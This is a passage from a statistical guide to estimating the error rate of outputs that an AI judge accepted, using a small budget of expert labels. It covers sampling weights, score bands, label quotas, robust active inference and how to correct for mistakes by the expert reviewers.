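| Square root of chance of error | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.246 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Square root of (1 − score) | 0.129 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 4.43 | 4.10 |

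Sampling in proportion to the chance of error gives exactly the same Horvitz-Thompson standard error as sampling with equal probabilities. Kang and colleagues show that the two designs are always equally good unless some outputs have no chance of being wrong. Proportional sampling gains precision in band D, where it finds many errors and each counts as only two outputs. It loses that gain in band A, where it finds few errors and each counts as almost 25.

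The square-root rule is optimal for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The best probabilities for the Hájek estimator are slightly more equal, but the difference in this example is less than 0.01 points.

In a simulation with a million records, Kang and colleagues also varied the exponent from 0 (equal probabilities) to 1 (proportional). Exponents near 0.5 worked best, and both extremes did poorly. Kang and colleagues used these weights to choose score cutoffs, which is a separate problem from estimating an error rate and has its own safeguards.

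### The danger of small probabilities

In the last row of the table, the auditor applies the correct rule to inaccurate chances, and the standard error rises to 4.43 points, far higher than with equal probabilities. Most of the increase comes from band D, where the high scores lead to small inclusion probabilities and large weights.

Suppose an auditor who trusts the judge gives each output in band D a sampling probability of 0.02. Each error found there counts as 50 outputs and adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. Band D's 25 errors should contribute 2.5 points, but their estimated contribution is always a multiple of 5. It is zero 60% of the time, 5 points 31% of the time, and at least 10 points 9% of the time. The estimate is unbiased over repeated samples, but the auditor draws only one. Band D alone contributes a standard error of 3.5 points, which is larger than the standard error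 for the entire pool under simple random sampling.

The auditor may see no sign of this problem, because if the sample contains no errors from band D, the band adds nothing to the estimated error rate or its estimated variance. The estimate then looks both low and precise.

Giving band D an inclusion probability of zero is worse still, because the Horvitz-Thompson estimate then averages 7.4% however many labels the auditor buys. Zero probabilities can arise by accident. Liu and colleagues tested a published method, RobustASI, that measures uncertainty as 1 − 2 × |score − 0.5|. An output with a score of exactly 1 therefore has zero uncertainty and can get an inclusion probability of zero. Liu and colleagues kept the resulting bias in their results, and changing the probabilities after the draw would not have removed it.

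Setting a minimum selection probability before the draw prevents both problems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a minimum when selecting AI agents' task attempts for human review. Its estimate also uses a model's predictions, but is exactly unbiased even if they are wrong, because the evaluator controls the selection probabilities. The paper therefore recommends random human audits over panels of AI judges whenever there is money for human labels.

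Kang and colleagues set a lower limit on the sampling probabilities by mixing 90% square-root weights with 10% equal weights. They found that some mixing was necessary to avoid catastrophic failures, and that equal-weight shares from 10% to 50% all worked well. Most of their experiments used budgets of 1,000 labels or more, and an auditor with 100 labels needs a larger share. In the running example, a 10% share makes the lowest possible probability 0.01, so one error could still move the estimate by 10 points. A 50% share raises the minimum to 0.05 and limits the effect of one error to 2 points.

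If the auditor's estimated chances of error are correct, the even mix increases the Horvitz-Thompson standard error only slightly, from 2.70 to 2.75 points. If the auditor has relied on the misleading scores, the mix reduces the standard error from 4.43 to 3.36 points.

Capping large weights after the labels arrive is not a substitute, because it biases the estimate downward. If an error drawn with a probability of 0.02 counts as 20 outputs instead of 50, the estimate will on average include only 40% of the errors among outputs drawn with that probability.

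### How to form the bands

The auditor has to fix the bands before seeing any labels. Suppose band A has 500 outputs and 50 labels, so each labeled output stands for ten. After finding an error, the auditor could redraw the boundaries so that this output is the only labeled one in a band of four. The error would then count as four outputs instead of ten, and the estimate would fall even though the outputs and labels were the same. The auditor could do this unintentionally, since a boundary just below the error can look natural on a chart.

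Many judges use only a few distinct scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test, so a boundary may fall in the middle of a large group of tied outputs. The simplest solution is to sort by score, order tied outputs randomly, and cut the list at the chosen positions. Any tie-breaking rule fixed in advance would keep the estimate unbiased, but random order prevents anyone from choosing which tied outputs go where. The same method settles ties at the edge of a top-*k* list.

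The best boundaries put outputs with a similar chance of error together. If labels are proportional to band size, the fraction of the variance that banding removes is about

[sum over bands of (*N*ₕ/*N*) × (*e*ₕ − *e*)²] / [*e* × (1 − *e*)]

The numerator measures how much the bands' error rates differ. In the running example, this fraction is 13%. Four bands of 250 would combine band D with band C and part of band B, and the fraction would fall to 7%. So narrower bands at the very top are worthwhile when the auditor suspects errors are concentrated there.

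Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) choose the boundaries automatically in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They predict the chance that each output is right, then form the bands with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that groups similar numbers. They prove that this is the best division for proportional labeling if the predictions are accurate. In their tests on image classifiers, the reduction in labels needed with ten bands ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another.

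Fogliato and colleagues recommend using as many bands as possible, since narrower bands contain more similar outputs. With a small budget, though, many bands leave too few labels for each one. Liu and colleagues tried 40 bands with 100 labels on one preference dataset, which left 30 of the bands with two labels each. Using 20 bands gave a slightly smaller error. An auditor needs at least two labels in a band to estimate its variance, and two are rarely enough. If 20% of a band's outputs are wrong, there is a 64% chance that both labeled outputs will be right, and the band's estimated error rate and variance will then both be zero.

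Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bands, or fewer when the budget is small. About five is reasonable for 100 labels. Any band too small to get several labels can be merged with its neighbor.

### When the top scores are nearly identical

If every output in the tail scores 0.99 or 1.00, score bands barely separate them. The auditor then needs to stratify by another variable that is available for every output and related to errors.

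The easiest information to obtain for forming bands is often a second judge's verdict. Suppose the second judge rejects 150 of the 1,000 outputs, of which 60 are wrong, and accepts 850, of which 39 are wrong. Splitting the outputs into two bands by verdict would reduce the variance by 18% and the standard error from 2.83 to about 2.6 points. The second judge should be as strong as possible, since Fogliato and colleagues found that, under proportional labeling, bands based on a stronger model's predictions were better on every task than bands based on the tested model's own. Judges often share mistakes, so the auditor still has to sample from the outputs that both accept.

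Prompt difficulty can separate the outputs more sharply. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, with up to 16 attempts per prompt, separate bands for easy and hard prompts would remove about half the variance. Real prompts aren't labeled easy or hard, but the share of a model's attempts that the judge rejects can be a rough measure of difficulty.

The number of attempts before acceptance is another such measure, and many systems already record it. Bands help substantially only when their error rates are very different. Rao and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 28% to 49%, but three bands of equal size with those error rates would remove only 3% of the variance.

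Dividing the pool on all these variables at once leaves few labels in each group. Four score bands, two verdicts from a second judge and three levels of difficulty make 24 groups, with about four labels each. If older labels are available, the auditor can instead combine the variables into a single predicted chance of error and divide the pool on that.

### Choosing between bands and individual weights

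In the running example, all outputs in a band have the same chance of error, so weighting them individually does not improve the estimate. Fixed quotas of 35, 30, 23 and 12 labels, close to the averages under the square-root rule, give a standard error of 2.5 points. Selecting outputs individually, with the same average number from each band, gives 2.62 points with the Hájek estimator because the actual number from each band varies by chance. Individual weights can help only if the auditor can distinguish likely errors from unlikely ones within a band.

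Evidence from language systems mostly favors bands. Liu and colleagues compared ten score bands with two published methods that select individual answers according to the judge's uncertainty, using a budget of 250 labels for each of 19 question-answering systems. One method had a smaller error than the bands for seven systems, and the other, RobustASI, for only four. RobustASI beat equal-probability selection for 18 of the 19 systems, so it would have looked very successful in a comparison with that method alone. It also exceeded the label budget in about 48% of runs. Neither method uses the square-root rule, but in a separate test, applying similar weights within the ten bands changed the mean squared error by between −5% and +1%, so the bands had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

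Weights do better when errors are very rare and the scores identify them well. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares bands, weights and a combination of the two on conventional classifiers. In the combined design, the auditor first fixes the number of labels in each band and then draws outputs within each band with unequal probabilities. The table shows the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of each design. A value of 2 means that the design needs roughly half as many labels for the same accuracy, and a value below 1 means that simple random sampling was better.

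| Dataset | Errors | Labels | Bands | Weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Weights had an advantage on MNIST partly because of the choice of bands. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro grouped images by the digit that the classifier had predicted, which is a poor guide to whether the prediction was wrong. Bands based on the classifier's confidence might have done much better. They also tried several exponents for the weights and reported representative results, whereas an auditor has to choose one before seeing any labels.

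Combining the designs doesn't always help. Proportional quotas stop the number of labels in each band from varying by chance, but they also prevent the weights from putting extra labels in the bands with the most errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats weights alone only when the gain from fixing the label counts is larger than the loss from giving up those extra labels. On a smaller set of digits, with 80 labels, weights alone were 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.20 times as efficient.

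An auditor with 100 labels and a judge of unknown quality should therefore start by stratifying the sample into a few bands. Weighting outputs individually is worth the extra risk if errors are around 1% or rarer and older labels from a similar pool have shown which outputs are likely to be wrong. Even then, the auditor should blend the weights with a large share of equal-probability sampling.

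## Dividing a small label budget across score bands

After fixing the bands, the auditor decides how many of the 100 labels each one gets. These numbers, called quotas, can't bias the estimate as long as every band gets at least one label, because the estimate weights each band by its size. But they greatly affect its precision. In the running example, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with the best quotas and 3.7 with quotas based on the judge's own confidence.

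### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation, which gives each band the same share of the labels as it has of the pool, gives a standard error of 2.65 points in the running example. To use it, the auditor needs only the band sizes and doesn't have to guess where the errors are.

An auditor who knows something about the error rates can do better by sending more labels to bands with a mixture of right and wrong outputs. If every output in a band is right, a single label gives the band's error rate exactly, and the same is true if every output is wrong. The standard deviation of the verdicts in a band measures this mixture:

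*S*ₕ = √[*e*ₕ × (1 − *e*ₕ)]

It is zero when the error rate is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the error rate is 50%. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of labels proportional to band size times this spread:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ / (sum of *N*ⱼ × *S*ⱼ over all bands)

For the running example, the calculation is:

| Band | Share of pool | Spread | Product | Labels |
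|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.196 | 0.098 | 37 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.081 | 31 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.400 | 0.060 | 23 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 9 |

The standard error falls to 2.49 points. Neyman allocation gives band D slightly fewer labels than the 12 it would get under the square-root rule for individual weights. That rule counts a band full of errors as a large source of variance, but a band's estimate has no variance when all its outputs are wrong.

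The formula follows from the value of one more label. If a band already has *n*ₕ labels, Liu and colleagues show that another one reduces the variance by

[(*N*ₕ/*N*) × *S*ₕ]² / [*n*ₕ × (*n*ₕ + 1)]

Under proportional allocation, an extra label in band D reduces the variance 5.5 times as much as an extra label in band A, so moving labels from A to D improves the estimate. Moving labels between bands stops helping once an extra label would reduce the variance by about the same amount in every band. To set whole-number quotas by the same principle, the auditor gives each band a minimum number of labels, then assigns the rest one at a time to the band where the next label reduces the variance most, skipping any band with no unlabeled outputs left.

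Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 11% compared with proportional allocation, which is worth about 11 extra labels. The possible gain depends on how much the spreads differ. If the smallest spread is *a* and the largest is *b*, and the sample is a small part of the pool, the reduction can't exceed

[(*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*)]²

When all the bands have error rates between 20% and 80%, their spreads lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and the reduction is at most 1.2%. Neyman allocation is therefore worth using mainly when some bands contain almost no errors and others contain many.

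Choi and colleagues compared the allocations using GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with bands based on the model's stated confidence. They simulated 5,000 audits with 200 labels each. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional quotas and 2.41 with Neyman quotas calculated from the true error rates. Equal quotas, which put the same number of labels in every band, gave an error of 4.56 points, much worse than the roughly 2.8 from a simple random sample. Most answers fell into a few large bands, so equal quotas put many labels in small bands that hardly affected the overall estimate. Equal quotas do much less harm in the running example, where the standard error is 2.72 points, because the band sizes are less extreme and the smallest bands have the largest spreads.

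The auditor can get most of the benefit without accurate error rates. Suppose they guess 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for the four bands, where 20% is less than half the true rate in band D. Because the guesses still put the bands in the right order, the resulting quotas of 40, 33, 20 and 7 give a standard error of 2.51 points, almost the same as the optimum.

### When some labels cost more than others

A long proof may take an expert hours to check, while a short answer takes minutes. If such differences follow the bands, the auditor should compare the value of each label with its cost. At the best allocation, the last hour or dollar spent reduces the variance by the same amount in every band, which means that

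*n*ₕ is proportional to *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ

where *c*ₕ is the cost of one label in band *h*. A band whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would. Choi and colleagues derive the same square-root rule for a related problem, how to divide money between human labels and calls to an automatic judge.

Suppose a label takes one hour in bands A, B and C and four hours in band D, and the experts have 100 hours. The rule gives quotas of about 34, 29, 21 and 4, for a total of 88 labels and a standard error of 2.76 points. The ordinary Neyman proportions would give 30, 24, 18 and 7 labels, with a standard error of 2.84 points. Adjusting for even a fourfold difference in labeling time lowers the standard error only slightly here, so auditors can ignore small differences.

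### Different questions need different quotas

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the error rate of the whole pool. An auditor may care more about the error rate among outputs scoring 0.98 or more, or in band D alone, whose outputs a best-of-*n* system would choose most often. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for all three error rates.

| Allocation | Labels in A, B, C, D | Whole pool | Scores of 0.98 or more | Band D |
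|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50, 30, 15, 5 | 2.83 | about 10 | over 20 |
| Proportional | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 2.65 | 9.1 | 21.2 |
| Neyman | 37, 31, 23, 9 | 2.49 | 6.9 | 15.1 |
| Equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.72 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| All of band D | 20, 17, 13, 50 | 3.29 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Judge's confidence | 64, 27, 8, 1 | 3.73 | 16.1 | 49.5 |

Checking all 50 outputs in band D settles that band's error rate, but it leaves only 50 labels for the other 950 outputs. Even with Neyman quotas for those 50 labels, the standard error for the whole pool rises to 3.29 points, higher than for a simple random sample. Under Neyman allocation, band D contributes only 9% of the variance, so eliminating its contribution can't make up for the labels taken from the other bands.

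The full check may still be the right choice. A developer who plans to show users only the outputs above 0.995 doesn't need a precise estimate of the error rate in band A. Starting with the highest-scored outputs also makes sense for someone who wants to find and remove errors. Labeling all of band D and 50 outputs from band C would find about 35 wrong outputs, compared with about 13 under Neyman allocation and 10 under proportional allocation. Those labels couldn't be used to estimate the pool's error rate, because none would come from bands A and B.

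Equal quotas are a reasonable compromise for an auditor who wants to report the error rate for each band as well as for the whole pool. Compared with Neyman quotas, they increase the whole pool's standard error by 0.23 points but more than halve band D's.

Choi and colleagues show that proportional allocation also gives the tightest bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the estimate is far off, whatever the error rates in the bands. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for one set of error rates, which the auditor has to know or guess.

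### Quotas based on the judge's confidence

The auditor could base that guess on the judge's own scores. If the judge gives an output a 97% chance of being right, the estimated spread to use in the Neyman formula is √(0.97 × 0.03). This requires no labels and works well if the judge's confidence is accurate.

In the running example, estimating each band's spread from the score at its middle gives 0.26, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05 for bands A to D, the reverse of the true order. The quotas become 64, 27, 8 and 1, and the standard error is 3.73 points. The 100 labels give only about as much precision as 60 labels from a simple random sample.

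Most of the estimate's inaccuracy comes from the single label in band D. That label represents all 50 outputs, so the band adds either 0 or 5 points to the estimate instead of the true 2.5.

A short formula shows which mistakes in the quotas matter most. Let *p*ₕ be the share of labels that band *h* gets and *q*ₕ its share under Neyman allocation. Ignoring the finite-population correction, the variance exceeds the minimum by the fraction

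sum over bands of (*p*ₕ − *q*ₕ)² / *p*ₕ

For the confidence-based quotas, this fraction is 1.10, so the variance is 2.1 times the minimum. Band D accounts for 0.72 of the 1.10, even though its quota is only about eight labels too small. The variance increases little when a band's quota is off by a factor of two, but a lot when it is off by a factor of nine.

Fisch and colleagues proposed this kind of quota for evaluating language models, and it helped in all three of their tests on real data. On galaxy images, it reduced the width of confidence intervals by about 10 percentage points more than proportional quotas did. The gains were smaller but still clear for document summaries and one question-answering system. These tests also used the judge's scores to correct the estimate, so the standard errors above don't apply to them directly.

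### How the quotas performed on 19 systems

Liu and colleagues ran a much broader test in October 2026, as part of their simulated audits of fully labeled data. Each sampling procedure had access to all the judge's scores but only the labels for the outputs it sampled. The researchers compared each estimate with the value calculated from the full set of labels. For fixed quotas, they could calculate the mean squared error exactly from the variance formula, without simulation.

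Three of the datasets contained human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. Two judges, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, scored every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores because judges can favor an answer because of its position. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, covered the 19 question-answering systems from the earlier comparisons. Each human verdict was the majority vote of five people, and an automatic scorer called AutoAIS was the judge.

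In the main comparison, the researchers obtained labels for a quarter of each pool and used ten score bands of roughly equal size, with at least two labels in each. For the preference datasets, they formed the bands separately within existing groups, such as coding and general questions. They compared proportional quotas with quotas based on the judge's confidence, keeping the bands, budget and estimator the same.

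The confidence-based quotas reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and increased it for the other six. The effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference datasets, they ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

The largest reduction was for the system RTR-2. In each of its five lowest-scored bands, people had either rejected every answer or accepted every one, so a single label would have been enough to determine that band's rate. The judge's scores correctly implied little variation in these bands, and the quotas moved labels to the bands where the verdicts differed.

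The largest increase was for a system called Post + reranking. Its top band had scores very close to 1, so the confidence-based rule treated the answers as almost certain to be right and cut the band's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Because the band had 100 answers, the cut multiplied the band's contribution to the variance by about six.

The second-largest increase, 51%, was for RTR + reranking. Both systems had used AutoAIS, the judge in this test, to rerank their candidates. Selecting on a noisy score tends to fill the top of the range with overrated outputs, which would explain why the judge's confidence was so misleading there. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be especially careful when the judge's scores have already been used to choose the outputs being audited.

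Accurate quotas could have helped much more on some datasets than others. The researchers used the full set of labels to calculate the spreads exactly and find the best possible quotas for each pool. Compared with proportional quotas, these reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, but by 8% to 11% on HelpSteer3 and by 8% to 69% across the question-answering systems.

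The effects were smaller with only 50 labels per question-answering system, ranging from a 29% reduction to a 28% increase, and 14 of the 19 systems benefited. The minimum of two labels per band used 20 of the 50 labels, so the quotas depended less on the judge's confidence.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of making a judge more confident (sharpening) or less confident (softening) without changing how it ranks the outputs. They raised each predicted probability to a power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Sharpening turned a probability of 0.80 into 0.94, and softening turned it into 0.67. They tried this on 27 combinations of dataset, target and judge, including the 19 question-answering systems. Sharpening increased the error in 26 of the 27, while softening reduced it in 20.

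Softening moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25 of the 27 combinations. In one case, it reduced the error even though the judge's average scores moved further from the human verdicts, so some of the benefit may come from less extreme quotas rather than more accurate probabilities. The experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

Softening the scores in the running example gives quotas of 56, 29, 12 and 3 labels and reduces the standard error from 3.73 to 2.88 points. The error is still larger than under proportional allocation, because the scores put the bands in the wrong order. Sharpening the scores instead would give band D only a quarter of a label.

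Quotas that improve most individual estimates can still lead to worse decisions. With 100 labels per system, an auditor would misidentify the best of the 19 systems 14% of the time with confidence-based quotas and 10% of the time with proportional quotas. The confidence-based quotas had made the estimate for the best system, RTR + reranking, much less precise. An auditor comparing several models should therefore choose quotas that reliably separate the leading candidates, even if other quotas give a smaller average error.

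### Minimum quotas and mixing

The simplest protection against misleading confidence is to set a minimum number of labels for each band, which limits how much any single verdict can move the estimate. With ten labels in band D, each label represents five outputs instead of 50.

Mixing works for quotas as well as for individual probabilities. The auditor averages their preferred quotas with proportional quotas. If the two sets have equal weight, every band gets at least half of its proportional quota. The table gives the standard error for the running example with each safeguard.

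| Safeguard | Proportional quotas | Neyman quotas | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 2.49 | 3.73 |
| At least 5 labels per band | 2.65 | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| At least 10 labels per band | 2.60 | 2.49 | 2.81 |
| Equal mix with proportional quotas | 2.65 | 2.53 | 2.89 |

Mixing is worse by 0.04 points when the auditor's information is accurate, but better by 0.84 points when the auditor has trusted the misleading scores. A minimum of ten labels per band is even better in this example because the smallest band has the largest spread. The minimum would be less useful with many small bands because it could use up most of the budget.

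### Active statistical inference and its robust version

The same problem arises when the auditor gives every output its own probability of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a method that combines a model's predictions with a sample of gold labels. The model predicts every label, and the gold labels correct its errors. The ideal selection probability for an output is proportional to

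√(expected squared error of the model's prediction)

If the model predicts that every output in the tail is right, the squared error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The expected squared error is then the probability that the output is wrong, so the formula becomes the square-root rule.

The expected error is unknown, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty. For numerical predictions, they train a second model on older labeled data to predict the size of the error. For yes-or-no labels, where *p* is the predicted probability of "yes", they make the selection probability proportional to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If the model predicts the more likely answer, this smaller value is its chance of error. The ideal rule uses the square root of that chance, so their rule favors uncertain outputs more heavily than the ideal rule does.

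To keep the model's confident mistakes from getting very small probabilities, Zrnic and Candès mix in equal probabilities, much as Kang and colleagues do:

final probability = (1 − *τ*) × uncertainty-based probability + *τ* × equal probability

If older labels are available, the auditor can choose the *τ* that would have given the smallest variance on them. Otherwise, the auditor can fix *τ* in advance. Zrnic and Candès use *τ* = 0.5 by default when they update the model during labeling.

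A fixed mix may be too cautious for a good model and not cautious enough for a bad one. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mix from the data. They use part of the budget for a first batch of labels, estimate from it where the model makes errors, and look for the mix with the smallest predicted variance.

This procedure can fail if the error estimates are wrong. Li and colleagues prove that if the auditor uses the same estimates to set the selection probabilities and to choose the mix, the calculation will always recommend no mixing, because the probabilities are already optimal according to those estimates. They instead assume that the estimates could be wrong by up to a certain total amount, and choose the mix that performs best in the worst case. They set this amount by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the estimates on part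 of the first batch and tests them on the rest. Unreliable estimates increase this amount, which moves the selection probabilities closer to equal.

The method's variance is guaranteed to be no larger than that of either equal-probability sampling or the original uncertainty-based rule, but only in the limit of large samples and only if the chosen mix converges to the best one. With tens of labels, an auditor can't count on either condition.

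Li and colleagues report results as effective sample sizes, the number of labels sampled with equal probability that would give the same precision. In an artificial test, they made the error estimates too low for difficult cases and too high for easy ones. With a budget of 1,400 labels from 7,000 cases, uncertainty-based sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, while the robust version had 1,491.

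The pattern was similar on real data. The researchers estimated public approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey taken after the 2020 US election. When they trained the predictive model on little data, uncertainty-based sampling gave less precise estimates than equal-probability sampling, and the robust version gave more precise estimates than both. In three further tests, they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to sample news articles, online requests and headlines for human annotation. The robust version was essentially never worse than the other two methods and was sometimes much better.

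RobustASI is Liu and colleagues' adaptation of this method. They found it less precise than score bands for most of the question-answering systems. On the preference datasets, it often fell back to almost equal probabilities, as intended, but its mean squared error was still 6% to 32% higher than with proportional bands. Its guarantee of being no worse than equal-probability sampling is weak when simple bands are much better than equal-probability sampling.

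In the test, the guarantee did not hold for Post + reranking, where the judge's confidence was very misleading. RobustASI's mean squared error was about 3% higher than that of equal-probability sampling with the same first batch. This is a small increase compared with the 72% from the unprotected quotas, although the two percentages have different baselines.

Li and colleagues recommend a geometric mix of the uniform and uncertainty-based probabilities, which multiplies powers of the two and rescales the result, because it performed best on their survey data. But if an output's uncertainty-based probability is zero, its mixed probability is also zero unless the mix is entirely uniform. This is how RobustASI could give some outputs no chance of selection. Ordinary averaging, which Zrnic and Candès use, always gives every output a chance. It is the better choice for an auditor with a small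 budget, who has too few labels to tune a more elaborate method and whose estimate would suffer more from a very small probability.

### A default and reasons to change it

For an auditor with scores but no relevant older labels, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional quotas within score bands. When the highest band is small, it is sensible to also set a minimum of about ten labels for it. In the running example, the four bands then get 47, 29, 14 and 10 labels. Compared with purely proportional quotas, this reduces the standard error for band D from 21 to 14 points and slightly lowers the standard error for the whole pool, to 2.60 points. If the auditor's suspicion is wrong and all four bands have the same error rate, the minimum increases the standard error for the whole pool by only about 1.5% of its value.

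The best reason to depart from proportional quotas is having older gold labels for outputs of the same kind, scored by the same judge and labeled under the same rules. The auditor can use them to estimate the spread in each band, set quotas accordingly, and then check those quotas by replay, as Liu and colleagues did. In a replay, the auditor treats the labels as unknown, draws many samples of the planned size, and compares the estimation errors under the new and proportional quotas. The replay labels should be separate from those used to set the quotas, or the new quotas will look better than they are.

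Older labels are most useful when they identify a large band with very few errors. If a random sample of 60 outputs from a band contained no errors, the band's error rate was probably below 5%, and the auditor can safely move some of its labels to other bands. Learning that two bands have error rates of 30% and 45% is much less useful, because their standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.50, so the best quotas are almost proportional to band size. Labels from before the model's latest round of training are weaker evidence, since training against the judge can change where the errors are.

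A high score alone is not a good reason to reduce a band's quota. An auditor without older labels could label a small first batch to set the remaining quotas, but that batch counts toward the 100 labels, and using it again to estimate the error rate can bias the estimate. If the expected gain from adjusting the quotas is only a few percent, the auditor should keep them proportional and focus on labeling accurately.

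## Getting gold labels and allowing for their errors

The calculations so far treat every expert verdict as correct. Experts do make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when few outputs are wrong. Suppose 2% of a tail of 1,000 outputs is wrong, and reviewers fail 3% of right outputs and miss 10% of wrong ones. They would fail 18 of the 20 wrong outputs, but also about 29 of the 980 right ones. The observed error rate would be 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. The same reviewers would distort other error rates less:

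| True error rate | Observed error rate | Share of failed outputs that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 9.9% (running example) | 11.6% | 77% |
| 23% | 23% | 90% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |

When the true error rate is 23%, the two kinds of labeling mistake cancel out, and above that the observed rate is too low. More labels of the same quality make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

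### How to run the review

The written definition of "wrong" has to cover borderline cases, such as a proof with a harmless slip in one line. The auditor should test the definition on a few outputs outside the sample.

Reviewers should not see the judge's score or which model wrote an output. A reviewer who knows that an output scored 0.99 may read it less carefully and so miss errors in the highest band. Showing outputs from all bands in one random order prevents fatigue from affecting one band more than another.

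OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter flagged. They formed their own judgments before seeing the automated analysis and escalated disagreements. The engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark), while the automated analysis found 200 (27.4%). Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

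Rare errors also give reviewers little reason to check carefully. In a tail with 2% errors, a reviewer who passes everything is right 98% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of paid workers who check an AI assistant's answers. It proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the assistant's errors become rarer.

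Their remedy is to plant answers known to be wrong and pay a bonus for catching them. In the simplest version of the model, effort is proportional to the share of planted errors times the value of the bonus, however rare natural errors are. Real mistakes that experts corrected in the past are the most natural errors to plant, although deliberately altered answers are easier to produce. Salaried experts may not need the bonus, but the auditor can also use planted errors to measure how many errors they miss, and outputs known to be right to measure how often they fail good work. The auditor leaves both kinds of control out of the estimate.

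*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used most of these safeguards to check whether images in two benchmarks had the right category. One volunteer judged 450 items without seeing any model's verdict. The items were 400 benchmark images, 20 repeats of earlier items, and 30 controls. Half of the controls had the right category and half had a wrong one. Guo settled the analysis plan before collecting any labels.

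The volunteer gave a definite verdict both times on 12 of the repeats, and the two verdicts always agreed. But the volunteer also passed 4 of the 14 wrong controls on which they reached a verdict. A reviewer can therefore be consistent and still miss many errors, which repeats alone would not detect. The volunteer failed none of the 15 right controls, but this is only weak evidence that they rarely fail right items, because someone who fails 10% of right items would still have a 21% chance of failing none of the 15.

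### Correcting the observed rate

If the auditor knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the observed rate. Let *e* be the true error rate, *a* the share of right outputs that reviewers fail, and *m* the share of wrong outputs that they miss. Then

observed rate = *e* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*) × *a*

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

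In the opening example, this is (4.74% − 3%) / 0.87 = 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews this correction, which comes from medical screening. The same algebra can correct for the judge's own error rates.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. Dividing by 1 − *a* − *m* increases the standard error even when the auditor knows both rates exactly. With a simple random sample of 100 from the running example, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for perfect reviewers. If the auditor estimates the rates from *k*ᵣ right controls and *k*ᵥ wrong ones, the variance becomes approximately

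[variance of observed rate + (1 − *e*)² × *a* × (1 − *a*) / *k*ᵣ + *e*² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *k*ᵥ] / (1 − *a* − *m*)²

With 25 right controls and 5 wrong ones, the standard error rises to 5.2 points. The uncorrected rate is only 1.7 points too high on average, so here the correction adds more error than it removes. Choi and colleagues point out that a larger audit cannot remove the uncertainty about the reviewers. Labeling all 1,000 outputs would still leave a standard error of nearly 4 points. When errors are rare, most of the controls should be right outputs, because the term for wrong controls contains *e*² and is then tiny.

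Edwards and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on one uninfected person's test. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

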